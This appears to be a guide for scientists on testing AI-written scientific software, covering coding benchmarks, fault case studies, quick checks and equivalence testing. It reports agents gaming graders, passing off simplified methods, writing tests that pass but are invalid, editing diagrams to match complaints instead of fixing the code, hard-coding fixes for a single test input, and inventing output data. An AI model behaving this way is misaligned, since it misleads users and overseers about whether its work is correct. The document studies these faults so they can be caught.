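Repairing a package is easier in one respect than writing a new program, because the surrounding code already works and shows how things should be done. FrontierSWE, made by the company Proximal, includes much larger projects. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents averaged 11 hours per task on the first version and failed almost every task. Soon afterward, in a post that Backlist reproduces, Proximal announced that Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, had "fully saturated" some tasks, meaning that it reached the top of their scale.

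The current version dates from September 2026 and has 34 tasks, some of them in scientific computing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another language, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity and training a weather-forecasting model. An agent has up to 20 hours for each task. Each attempt receives a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and the headline score is the average over five attempts at every task. Because attempts can receive partial credit, an average of 50 per cent could mean that an agent finished half the tasks and made no progress on the rest, or that it half-finished every task. Someone who wants a working program therefore needs to know how many attempts scored 100 per cent.

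Users also usually ask for changes to a new program, such as another feature or a faster version. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on such changes with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests in which every step starts from the agent's own earlier code. In results published in November 2026, the best of nine leading models solved 18.5 per cent of the tasks, and all nine failed the same 38.

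A success rate of 18.5 per cent is compatible with a high success rate at each step. If an agent completes each step independently with probability p, it completes a chain of ten with probability p¹⁰, so 18.5 per cent requires a p of only about 0.84. The steps are not independent, since a poor early design makes every later step harder, but the calculation shows why a good first version is weak evidence about the tenth. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar limit, with leading agents solving fewer than 30 per cent of its 20 very long tasks. In 13.8 per cent of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grader to avoid doing the work as intended.

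These benchmarks mostly cover general software, and their agents work alone. A scientist who checks intermediate results and redirects the agent may get better results than the agents did in these tests.

### General agents and specialised ones

Some research groups have built agents for a single field, and they usually report that theirs beats a general coding agent. *El Agente Quntur* (Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 58 cooperating agents that runs calculations in the quantum-chemistry program ORCA. *LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for lattice QCD, which calculates the properties of particles such as protons by placing quarks and the forces between them on a grid. Cliff Kerr of the Institute for Disease Modeling described a simpler approach in his SciPy conference talk *Vibes, meet rigor* (2026). His team gave a general agent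 instruction files and look-up tools for Starsim, the team's own program for modelling the spread of disease.

| Field | Model and date | Grading rule | Specialised | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry (Quntur) | Claude Opus 4.5, September 2026 | Average mark out of 100 from experts, 17 tasks, five runs each | 90.5 | 61.7 |
| Lattice QCD (LQCDMaster) | GPT-5.4, July 2026 | Output matches expert-written code to about 10⁻¹² | 63 of 70 tasks | 0 of 20 tasks (Claude Code, model not named) |
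| Disease modelling (Starsim) | Claude Opus 4.6, July 2026 | Automated tests on an exam | 91% | 70% |

The value of these comparisons depends on how well the researchers equipped the general agent. The LQCDMaster comparison has the weakest baseline. Claude Code received the relevant software library's documentation, but not LQCDMaster's specialised instructions or the tool that works out its most error-prone algebra. It attempted only the 20 simplest tasks and never produced a script that ran. Gao and colleagues do not name the model Claude Code used, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the tools.

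LQCDMaster's own result is much stronger, because the researchers compared each output number by number with that of an expert-written program for the same task. All 70 generated scripts ran, but seven gave different numbers. Three of these differed only by an overall sign, which is a matter of convention. The other four, all from the most complicated class of calculation, were wrong even though they had passed the automatic checks. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and changed nothing else, the number of matches fell to 56.

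The quantum-chemistry comparison is fairer. Both systems used Opus 4.5, and Claude Code had web search and basic instructions for running ORCA. It also processed about four times as much text as Quntur, an average of 110.4 million tokens against 28.3 million, so a shortage of computing can't explain its lower mark. But Quntur's developers designed both the tasks and the marking scheme, which gives separate marks for planning, building the molecule's geometry, running the calculation and analysing the result, and Quntur has agents dedicated to those same stages. A mark of 90.5 doesn't mean that 90.5 per cent of the answers were right. Anthropic had also released several stronger models by September 2026, which might have narrowed the gap.

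Kerr's experiment best isolates the effect of the tools because it tested the same model with and without them. Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 30 per cent to 9 with the tools, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with them (78 per cent) than Opus did without them (70). But the team based the exam on Starsim's online documentation, and Claude Code drafted the tools' instruction files from Starsim's tutorials and user guide before the developers revised them. The exam was therefore not truly held-out data, and some of the gain may have come from giving the agent pages that contained the answers. The result is still useful to people who want ordinary, documented features of Starsim, but it is weaker evidence of how well the tools would help with a disease model that the documentation doesn't cover.

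Specialised information doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues ran two models on 91 of their tasks with and without scientific notes, such as equations, expected properties and expert diagnoses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks with the notes and 15 without. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with them and 33 without, and in some cases it seems to have settled too early on the explanation in the notes. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 tasks only without the notes and eight only with them, and 20 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved nine tasks only with the notes and three only without them, and 12 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

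Together, these results justify somewhat more initial confidence in an agent whose tools specialists have checked. A specialised agent's output still needs checking, as LQCDMaster's four wrong calculations show.

### What a passing score leaves out

A model can score much higher on SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known coding benchmark, than on benchmarks of scientific tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python packages and uses the packages' own tests to grade solutions. As of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0 per cent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which is now an archive. The same model solved 47.9 per cent of the tasks in *SWE-bench Science* and 30.0 per cent in Terminal-Bench-Science. Its SWE-bench Verified score is therefore not an estimate of how likely it is to get a scientist's program right.

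According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value even for general software, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write the tests in pull requests to check one specific change, so these tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores by passing incorrect code.

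Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, can affect any benchmark built from public code fixes, including *AInsteinBench*, because the maintainers' solutions are on the web. Datacurve tried to avoid it in DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects. Datacurve never submitted the solutions to those projects, and agents work without internet access. DeepSWE's graders check what the program does, however the agent wrote it.

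Code can pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to the people who would have to maintain it. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python packages review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. One of the packages was scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that many scientists use. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes approved would score 50 per cent. After that adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests would still not have been merged.

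Some rejections were about style. Others were because the change broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem, and these matter more to someone who only needs correct results. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and it had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer. METR therefore does not present the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

The gap was still large in newer models in July 2026. Senior SWE-Bench, which tests more demanding software work, has a basic solve rate for code that behaves correctly and a "tasteful" rate for code that is also well designed. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8 per cent, but its tasteful rate was only 15.9 per cent (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*). Claude Fable 5 had a lower basic rate, 46.5 per cent, but a higher tasteful rate, 29.1 per cent. The better model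 therefore depends on whether anyone will have to maintain the code. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the best tasteful rate to 39.3 per cent, according to Snorkel AI.

A single average also hides how consistent a model is. A later update, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026), introduced two measures based on three attempts at each task. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and pass^3 is the share it solves all three times. A model with a 60 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt would have a pass@3 of about 94 per cent and a pass^3 of about 22 per cent. Karpathy drew the same distinction between any() and all(), but for inputs rather than attempts. Pass@3 is closer to the experience of a vibe coder who keeps asking until something works, but they benefit from the extra attempts only if they can recognise a correct one.

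FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, judges code by whether a project's maintainer would accept it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. In version 1.1, a change had to pass held-out tests and meet a maintainer's requirements for correct behaviour, avoiding damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 per cent, in the comparison Anthropic published the following month in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A maintainer may refuse code that computes everything correctly, so the other 50.9 per cent is not a rate of wrong answers.

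## Common faults in AI-written scientific code and quick checks that expose them

Accounts by people who built or tested AI-written programs in 2025 and 2026 are a better guide to where to look for faults than benchmark scores, which indicate only how likely a program is to contain one. The accounts help because similar faults turn up in fields as different as genomics, fluid dynamics and ecology. A tester who knows what to try can expose many of these faults in minutes or hours.

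*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts agents' errors by effect. A benign error, such as a time step of 1 femtosecond where the user asked for 2, does little harm. A loud error crashes the program or gives absurd results, as when an agent sets the temperature to 3,000 kelvin instead of 300. A silent error, which a misused analysis option can cause, gives no such warning. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave an astrophysics agent a single attempt at each task and found that silent errors were the main failure.

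Automated mathematical checks can catch silent errors, although the atomistic framework's developers say that only inspecting the simulation script can. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that such checks cut silent failures from 42 per cent to 1.5 per cent of 134 test cases. In one example, a simulation produced smooth temperature fields but stresses that were wrong by a factor of three, because its time step exceeded a stability limit like the one for the rod. Rerunning with half the time step should expose a fault like that, even if nobody reads the code.

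### A simpler method than the one requested

James Ferguson built svb, a library that compresses the raw signal from DNA sequencing machines, with Claude Code and the models Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. In the field report by Li and colleagues, he describes how the agent repeatedly tried to replace the specified method with a simplified, incorrect one. It also wrote plausible tests that passed but were not valid. Ferguson caught the substitutions by reading the code at every iteration, which a vibe coder would not do.

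A tester can check a compression program without reading its code by compressing a file with the new program and decompressing it with an established one, then doing the reverse. A round trip through the new program alone proves much less. Suppose the format requires each number to be stored as its difference from the one before, so that 500, 503, 501 becomes 500, 3, −2. If the agent leaves this step out of both the compressor and the decompressor, the original numbers come back perfectly, but no other program can read the file correctly. Ferguson's automated tests exchange data between svb and the most widely used existing library.

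A case from engineering shows how convincing a substituted method can look. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a simulation of a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, from methane on copper foil. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics built it in April and May 2026, once with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Opus 4.6. Let Y be the methane's share of the gas by mass, u the gas velocity and ρ the density. The flow should carry methane according to the term

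∇·(ρuY),

but both assistants used ∇·(uY), which is right only if the density is constant. In this reactor the gas warms from 300 to 1,273 kelvin and expands about fourfold.

In steady flow along a line, ignoring diffusion, the correct term keeps ρuY constant. Because ρu is also constant, the methane share Y doesn't change. The wrong term keeps uY constant, so when the gas speeds up fourfold, Y falls to a quarter, although nothing has consumed any methane. In the simulation, which included diffusion, the methane share fell to about 27 per cent of its inlet value, just as if a chemical reaction had used up the gas. One run with the reaction switched off exposes the fault, because the methane share should then be the same everywhere.

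In the surface chemistry, Claude left out a factor that slows growth as the copper fills up. This and other errors made the surface fill about 200 times too fast. Over three revisions, the agent defended its wrong results with arguments based on the Damköhler number, the ratio of reaction speed to transport speed. A tester could check the code without assessing those arguments by starting the simulation with the copper already full, when the deposition rate should be zero.

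This is one project by one researcher, so it can't show how common such faults are. Chiang and He also gave the assistants explicit rules from the literature, including the correct transport term. The final stage then took 91 per cent fewer prompts with GPT and 64 per cent fewer with Claude, but two kinds of hidden fault persisted: simulations that converged with the wrong physics, and unchecked values that carried over from one stage to the next.

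### The right method with the wrong numbers

In the same project, GPT set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the error survived 13 further prompts. A pocket calculator would have exposed it. Gas enters at 100.5 cubic centimetres a minute, measured at atmospheric pressure p₀ and a temperature T₀ of 273 kelvin. The tube's cross-section A is 5.07 square centimetres, the pressure p in the reactor is 106.6 pascals, and the inlet temperature T is 300 kelvin. With Q for the flow, the velocity is

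v = (Q/A) × (p₀/p) × (T/T₀) ≈ 3.45 m/s.

Using the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin for T gives 14.6, which is probably where the wrong number came from.

Agents that run existing simulation programs make similar mistakes. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, includes fluid simulations in which the agent described the physics correctly in its reply but entered settings that contradicted it. Some agents set the wrong boundary condition, and others kept the tolerances from a tutorial. In eight of one group of 20 failed runs, changing a single word or line of the agent's set-up produced a correct result. The agents had checked row counts and file shapes, which reveal a missing or truncated file but not a wrong value. Checking the values at the edges of the simulated region is more useful. For example, the velocity at a stationary wall should normally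 be zero.

A wrong number can also come from a misunderstanding of the data. Bluecology blog's *Vibe coding with AI agents is not for scientists* describes an analysis of turtle nesting from 2025. The field team had monitored a beach every night for three months but recorded only the nests they saw. When asked for the mean number of nests per night, the agent divided the total by the number of dates in the file, which left out every night without a nest. If a team found 60 nests on 30 of 90 nights, this method would give 2 nests per night instead of 0.67.

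Running the program on three nights of made-up data would expose the error. If there are two nests on the first night and none on the others, the mean should be 0.67 nests per night. Making up the data also shows that the request is incomplete, because a file that lists only nests doesn't show which nights the team was on the beach.

### Pictures that look right

Plots are the natural way to check a program without reading it, but agents have been poor judges of them. Ferguson's agents approved kuva plots with overlapping labels, a wrong axis, or flipped or rotated elements. A flipped element is more dangerous than an overlapping label because an upside-down heat map can still look normal.

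Lopsided data makes this kind of fault visible. To check a heat map, a tester can plot a grid of zeros, three rows by five columns, with a single 1 in the first row and fourth column. Any flip or rotation moves the bright cell. Ferguson used Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models may inspect images better, but this test takes a minute and does not depend on the model.

An agent can also respond to a reported error by changing the display instead of fixing the code. Jesse Meyer, a computational biologist at Cedars-Sinai, was using an agent to build an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. He checked the agent's work using diagrams of the network and told it what looked wrong. Meyer told Strachan (2026, *Vibe Coding Comes to Omics*) that he eventually realised the agent was changing the diagram to match his comments and leaving the faulty network code alone.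 Julian (2026, *Vibe-Reporting Comes to Omics?*) argues that Meyer caught this only because he understands autoencoders, and that someone else would have accepted the correct-looking diagram.

Two checks would have helped even a user who doesn't know the subject well. The first is to look at version control, which lists the files each change touched. If a "corrected" network comes with changes only to the plotting file, the network hasn't changed. The second is to count the network's parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training. A standard layer that connects 100 inputs to 20 outputs has 100 × 20 weights and 20 offsets, or 2,020 parameters, and the layer back to 100 outputs has 2,100. If the diagram shows those two layers, the machine-learning library should report 4,120 parameters. If the total is different, the diagram doesn't match the network.

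### When the check is at fault

AI agents can also change correct code because a test is wrong. This happened with HelixForge, a program that inserts mutations into sequencing data. Reads normally come from DNA's two strands in roughly equal numbers, so the developers had an audit that looked for imbalances. An early version of the audit raised a false alarm because of downsampling, which keeps only some of the reads, and agents altered the GPU code in response.

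Chance alone can make a small sample look unbalanced. If ten reads come from the two strands at random, eight or more will come from the same strand about 11 per cent of the time. With 100 reads, a split of 80 to 20 or worse almost never happens by chance. An audit that flags any sample with at least 80 per cent of its reads on one strand would therefore raise many false alarms on small samples.

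Before anyone changes the program, they should run the failing check on data known to be good. For the strand audit, that means unedited real reads, downsampled in the same way. If the audit rejects those too, the fault is in the audit. This matters more when an agent works unattended, because it may keep changing correct code until the faulty check passes.

Textbook answers can mislead in the same way. One of Chiang and He's criteria was that gas in the middle of the tube should move at twice the inlet velocity. This is true of smooth, fully developed flow in a round tube. Their final model uses a flat two-dimensional channel, where the factor is 1.5, so a tester who reused the old criterion would reject correct code.

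### Input that the code drops or mishandles

Early versions of HelixForge also mishandled overlapping edits. If a user asks the program to delete the third to fifth letters of a sequence and also to replace the fourth, the requests conflict. A program that carries them out in whatever order they arrive will produce a genome that looks normal but doesn't match the list of inserted mutations. The MinosAI team fixed this by requiring HelixForge to stop with a clear error whenever it can't make an edit safely. One file with two conflicting requests is enough to test for this fault.

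Xu and Qin (2026), in *LLM-assisted development of Rust for high-performance bioinformatics software*, describe three faults from their work on hickit_rs, a program that processes data about which parts of a genome touch each other inside the cell. They found the same faults again while rewriting two other tools.

One fault has been called layer misidentification: the AI tries to repair the part of the program where the symptom appears, although the cause is in another part. In one case, a program read far fewer records than its input file contained, even though the code that interprets the records passed every check. A gzip file can consist of several compressed pieces joined end to end, and the program's decoder stopped after the first piece without reporting an error. The AI kept proposing repairs to the code that interprets the records. A tester can expose the fault by decompressing the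 file with a standard tool, counting the records and comparing the total with the program's count.

The second fault is semantic drift, a change in meaning during translation. When the AI rewrote an old script in another language, it kept the main logic but lost the script's handling of blank lines, trailing spaces and the ends of files. The new program passed its tests on clean data but gave slightly different statistics on real data. A tester can check for this fault by adding a few trailing spaces and a final blank line to a file that works. The program should give the same answer, or report an error if the format forbids such changes.

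The third fault is goal substitution. To make a failing test pass, Claude Code wrote a fix specific to that test's input file and left the underlying algorithm incomplete. All the tests passed until Xu and Qin switched to a different real sample. They recommend adding at least one new file from a different dataset each time the agent revises the code.

### Results that nobody computed

Some programs produce the expected files without doing the calculation, so a complete set of output files proves little. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of 30 physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The failures included output data invented to satisfy the required file format. The best system, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92 per cent for delivering everything the task required but 21 per cent for the accuracy of the data. These figures date from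 March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

Partly invented data is harder to notice. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that an agent asked to read experimental measurements off a published figure made up some of them. The developers had to redo the work by hand. Plotting the extracted points over the original figure takes a few minutes and would show any that don't match it.

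If a program is supposed to analyse a file, the simplest test is to move the file somewhere else and run the program again. It should stop with an error. If it still produces results, they came from a stored copy or a built-in example, or an agent made them up.

### Five checks, from the cheapest up

A tester can look for these faults in a fixed order without knowing a program's history. If the program is small, the tester might finish all five checks in an afternoon.

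One check is to **install the program on a fresh virtual machine**, following the written instructions exactly. Many programs written by people fail this check. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ana Trisovic and colleagues of more than 9,000 published R scripts, of which 74 per cent failed on their first run in a clean environment and 56 per cent still failed after automated cleaning. They also cite a 2019 study by Serghei Mangul and colleagues of 98 omics tools, which analyse large sets of biological data such as genomes. The documented instructions did not work for 57.1 per cent of the tools, and 27.6 per cent did not work even with manual intervention. Each failure took about 70 extra minutes on average.

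A failed installation suggests that nobody except the maker has run the program, which is harder to excuse now that an agent can write and test an installation script with little effort. It does not make a vibe-coded program worse than ordinary academic software, and it does not show whether the calculations are right. The check is worth repeating on a second operating system, given what happened with the NMR scripts.

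**Running the tool on data its maker never used can expose faults.** Real data is better than made-up data because it contains irregularities nobody would think to invent. Philip Ewels found that many problems in RustQC, his combined quality-control program, appeared only with files of realistic size. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether all the input records are accounted for at the end, and look for impossible values such as a negative mass. A new dataset is also the most direct test for goal substitution.

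One quick check is to **give the program malformed input**, such as an empty file, a truncated file, a missing column, a word where a number belongs, or two contradictory instructions. The program should stop, report the problem and leave no output that someone could mistake for a real result. Agents don't always build programs this way. Ewels had to push his to make errors and unsupported features "fail loudly" instead of silently returning wrong answers.

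**Hard-coded and placeholder results.** A tester can look for these with a text search, without understanding the program. Words like "placeholder", "dummy", "mock", "TODO" and "fallback" often mark unfinished work, and a call to a random-number generator is suspicious in a program that should have no randomness. The tester should also search for the numbers in the published example. If the published answer is 0.8347 and that number appears in the code, the program may not be calculating it. Many hits will be harmless, since test files normally contain expected answers. The search also misses constants that an agent has fitted to make a test pass, because they look like any other number in a formula.

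One quick check is to **change an input whose effect is known**. With the reaction switched off, the methane should stay constant. The rod's ends sit in ice water, so doubling its starting temperatures in Celsius should double every later temperature. Shuffling the rows of a table should leave its mean unchanged. These tests need some knowledge of the subject, but much less than calculating the right answer does.

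Richard Morey's display with the hidden z-test would pass the first four checks. It would fail the fifth only if the tester thought to lower the sample size and knew that the threshold for a significant result should then rise. The fifth check is therefore the strongest, and it depends the most on the tester.

### Testing the tests

Many AI-written programs come with hundreds of tests, but the number means little, as the invalid tests in svb show. Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. The tester copies the program, plants one small defect in the copy, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the defect. The tester then restores the code and tries a different defect. Free tools automate this for most common languages.

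The planted defects should resemble real ones. Agents rewriting STAR, a program that aligns RNA data, wrote "greater than or equal to" where the original had "greater than". Developers found the error by tracing individual reads through both programs. A mutation tool can plant this kind of defect.

Suppose a tester plants 20 defects in a simulation program and its tests catch 12. The mutation score is 12/20, or 60 per cent. The breakdown might look like this:

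| Planted defect | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sign or constant in a formula | 8 | 7 |
| Shifted index or loop limit | 4 | 3 |
| Changed boundary condition or default setting | 4 | 1 |
| Removed error check | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The breakdown is more useful than the score because it shows where to add tests first. These tests cover the formulas well but rarely detect a wrong boundary condition or a missing error check. The tester should examine each of the eight missed defects, because some may have no effect on the output. For example, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" makes no difference if the two quantities are never equal. If two of the eight are harmless, excluding them raises the score to 12/18, or 67 per cent.

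The score is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 defects. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so another random set of 20 could easily have produced 10 or 14 catches instead of 12.

A score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the program is correct. It can support a rough estimate of the faults that remain, if real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones. Suppose the same tests have already exposed six real faults. The tests missed eight planted defects for every 12 they caught, so the estimate is

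6 × 8/12 = 4 real faults still in the code.

The assumption is doubtful for AI-written code. A planted defect is usually a one-line change, whereas the agents in svb and the graphene reactor chose the wrong method altogether, so the estimate is probably too low for such programs.

A more serious limit of mutation testing is that it doesn't check whether the expected answers are right. The faulty rod program gives a little under 47 degrees when the true answer is 50. If an agent copies that output into a test as the expected value, the test will pass. It will also catch most planted defects, because almost any change to the code changes the result. A program that is wrong every time could therefore have a mutation score close to 100 per cent, so at least some expected values have to come from outside the program.

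A Claude Code plugin described in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) now automates much of this work for people rewriting an old program. Claude first analyses the old code, maps how its parts depend on each other, and turns its behaviour into testable rules that cite the relevant source code. The user approves a plan before the rewriting begins. Claude then runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, with declared tolerances for results that involve rounding. It also generates extra edge cases and plants defects to check that the tests catch them.

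The plugin gives one of three verdicts. PROVEN is the best, PARTLY PROVEN comes with a list of what is missing, and NOT PROVEN means nothing ran, something differs or a test failed. Even PROVEN is not a mathematical proof, because it rests on the inputs that Claude tried. A faithful rewrite will also reproduce any fault in the old program. The plugin needs an old program to compare with, which many vibe-coded programs don't have.

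Deliberately planted defects can show whether a program's tests catch errors. Anthropic's 2026 guide to moving large programs into a new language recommends running the tests on the original code to confirm that they pass, then on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail. One of the guide's examples is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Claude Code produced about a million lines of new code for Bun in less than two weeks, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before the developers adopted it. Nineteen faults still came to light afterwards, and the developers have since fixed them all.

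## Comparing new code with an established program

Many AI-written scientific programs do the same job as an older program, but may be faster, easier to install, or written in a language that more people can maintain. They are much easier to test than programs with no predecessor, because the older program can serve as the oracle. In equivalence testing, the tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs, without having to read either program's code. Philip Ewels built RustQC, his combined quality-control program, in Rust, a language he had never written. He relied on comparisons with the original tools instead of reviewing the code line by line.

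The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reference program whose results people already rely on.
2. Fix its version, its settings and the input files.
3. Decide which parts of the output must match.
4. Set the tolerance before running the comparison.
5. Run both programs on realistic data of a realistic size.
6. Explain every difference that remains.

The version of the established program matters because an update can change its output. Ewels compared RustQC with samtools 1.22.1 and RSeQC 5.0.4, among others. *AI & Provenance*, part of the documentation from Seqera, where he works, warns that RustQC's output may differ from that of later releases until someone repeats the comparison.

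Testers have to set the tolerance before they compare outputs, because people are tempted to call any difference small once they have seen it. Running the reference program twice, on different machines or with different random seeds, gives the lower limit, since a new program can't be expected to match the reference more closely than those two runs match each other. The upper limit is the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the reference varies by 0.001 between runs, and a difference of 0.05 would change a diagnosis, 0.01 is a reasonable tolerance. If the reference varies enough between runs to change the diagnosis, it isn't good enough to be the oracle.

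The last step takes the longest because the size of a difference alone doesn't show its cause. A difference of 0.1 per cent may be harmless rounding, or it may come from a fault that produces much larger errors on other inputs.

### How closely the outputs should match

The right kind of match depends on what the new program is allowed to change. Four projects in the field report by Li and colleagues used four different standards.

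| Kind of match | Project | What had to agree | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | HI.SIM | The whole output | The method and the arithmetic stay the same |
| Numerical tolerance | MHCflurry | Every predicted number | The method stays the same but rounding may differ |
| Chosen quantities | rustar-aligner | Five fields of each alignment | Some of the output can differ without harm |
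| Proxy for quality | hifiasm | The order of DNA reads | Several different outputs could be equally good |

Requiring the new program's output to match the old one's byte for byte is the strictest standard and the easiest to check, since any difference is a failure. This suited HI.SIM, the DNA read simulator, because its agent made only local changes, such as copying less data and writing to disk in larger batches. Running time fell by 23.72 per cent with GPT-5.2 and later by a further 9.5 per cent of the remaining time with GPT-5.6, a total cut of 31 per cent. Because HI.SIM adds random errors to its reads, identical output also requires both versions to draw the same random numbers in the same order.

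Even this standard covers only the inputs tested. All four of HI.SIM's benchmark workloads had an average error rate of 1 per cent. The agent also corrected a buffer-size calculation after reads with many insertions exposed a fault in it. Anyone simulating much noisier reads should therefore repeat the comparison at their own settings.

Identical bytes are too much to ask when the arithmetic changes. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that moves to a different numerical library will have many such differences, and it needs a tolerance like

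|new − old| ≤ a + r × |old|.

Here r is the relative tolerance and a is the absolute tolerance. With r at 0.001 and a at 0.000001, a prediction of 20,000 may differ by 20, and a prediction of 5 by about 0.005. The absolute tolerance matters for answers at or near zero. Without it, a new value of 0.0000000001 would fail the comparison if the old value was exactly 0.

MHCflurry, the immunology program, needed this kind of match when its developers moved it from the machine-learning library TensorFlow to PyTorch. They compared the two versions on 315 combinations of a protein fragment and an allele, one of the gene variants that determine which fragments a person's cells display. Every predicted quantity had to agree within small absolute and relative tolerances. The developers don't report the sizes of these tolerances, so readers can't tell how strict the test was.

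Their best decision was to load the released model's trained weights into the new version unchanged. If they had trained a new model, its predictions would have differed slightly even if the conversion was correct, and those differences could have hidden a mistake. They found several mistakes. For example, two networks that looked the same could have different default rules for handling the ends of a sequence.

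GPT-5.5 proposed ways to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles a genome from long, overlapping reads. To check the new versions, Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI judged that requiring byte-identical output was too strict and that fully assessing assembly quality was too complex. The test instead used simulated reads, whose true order is known, and checked whether the assembly still put them in the right order. Shringarpure rejected any version whose score differed from the original's by more than 10⁻¹².

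Checking the order of the reads can miss wrong letters in the assembled sequence. Such errors are a real possibility when an agent is looking for speed, and one early proposal was to run fewer rounds of error correction. On real human reads, Shringarpure also compared the number of overlaps the two versions found, and the counts differed by 43 out of 10.77 million. This is reassuring, but two programs can find the same number of overlaps without finding the same ones. Someone who plans to study single-letter mutations in the assembly should compare the letters too.

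### Rewriting STAR

STAR, a program with more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, finds where in a genome RNA sequencing reads came from. Many laboratories depend on it, but its active development seems to have ended. Contributors from two research-software communities, scverse and nf-core, used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to write a replacement in Rust called rustar-aligner, which scverse maintains.

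The developers ran the new program and STAR 2.7.11b on 10,000 yeast reads, with the same genome index and settings. They compared five fields for each alignment: its position, the code describing how the read lines up with the genome, a confidence score for the placement, the number of places where the read fits, and a flag for whether the two reads of a pair lie together as expected.

The agents stalled at about 90 per cent agreement. Several faults masked one another, so correcting any one of them made the overall score worse, and the agent then undid the correction. For example, an aligner might give every alignment one point too many and also set its acceptance threshold one point too high. These errors cancel, so if an agent corrects only the first, the aligner will reject some good alignments and the correction will look like a mistake.

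The developers solved this problem by letting the agent add debugging output to STAR itself. They could then follow a single read through both programs and find the first step where the two differed. Tracing also helped when the agent repeatedly based decisions on STAR code that applies only to long reads. Editing that code changed nothing, so the agent had to look elsewhere. During this work, the developers accepted that overall agreement would sometimes fall.

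Others have automated this kind of tracing. Henriksson, in *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics language*, describes about 40 attempts to translate existing packages with agents, mostly using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One tool from that project records a short fingerprint of each function's inputs and outputs in the original program and its translation. The first function with matching inputs but different outputs is the place to look for the error.

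rustar-aligner eventually reached 99.815 per cent agreement with STAR on single reads and 99.883 per cent on paired reads. Neither program aligned a read that the other left out. These percentages exclude ties, however. A read from a repeated stretch of DNA can fit several places equally well, and an aligner has to mark one of them as primary. Without the exclusion, agreement on the position of single reads was 96.5 per cent, according to scverse's *STAR compatibility*. Of the 313 disagreements, the developers classed 299 as ties. The counts for paired reads imply a raw agreement of about 97 per cent.

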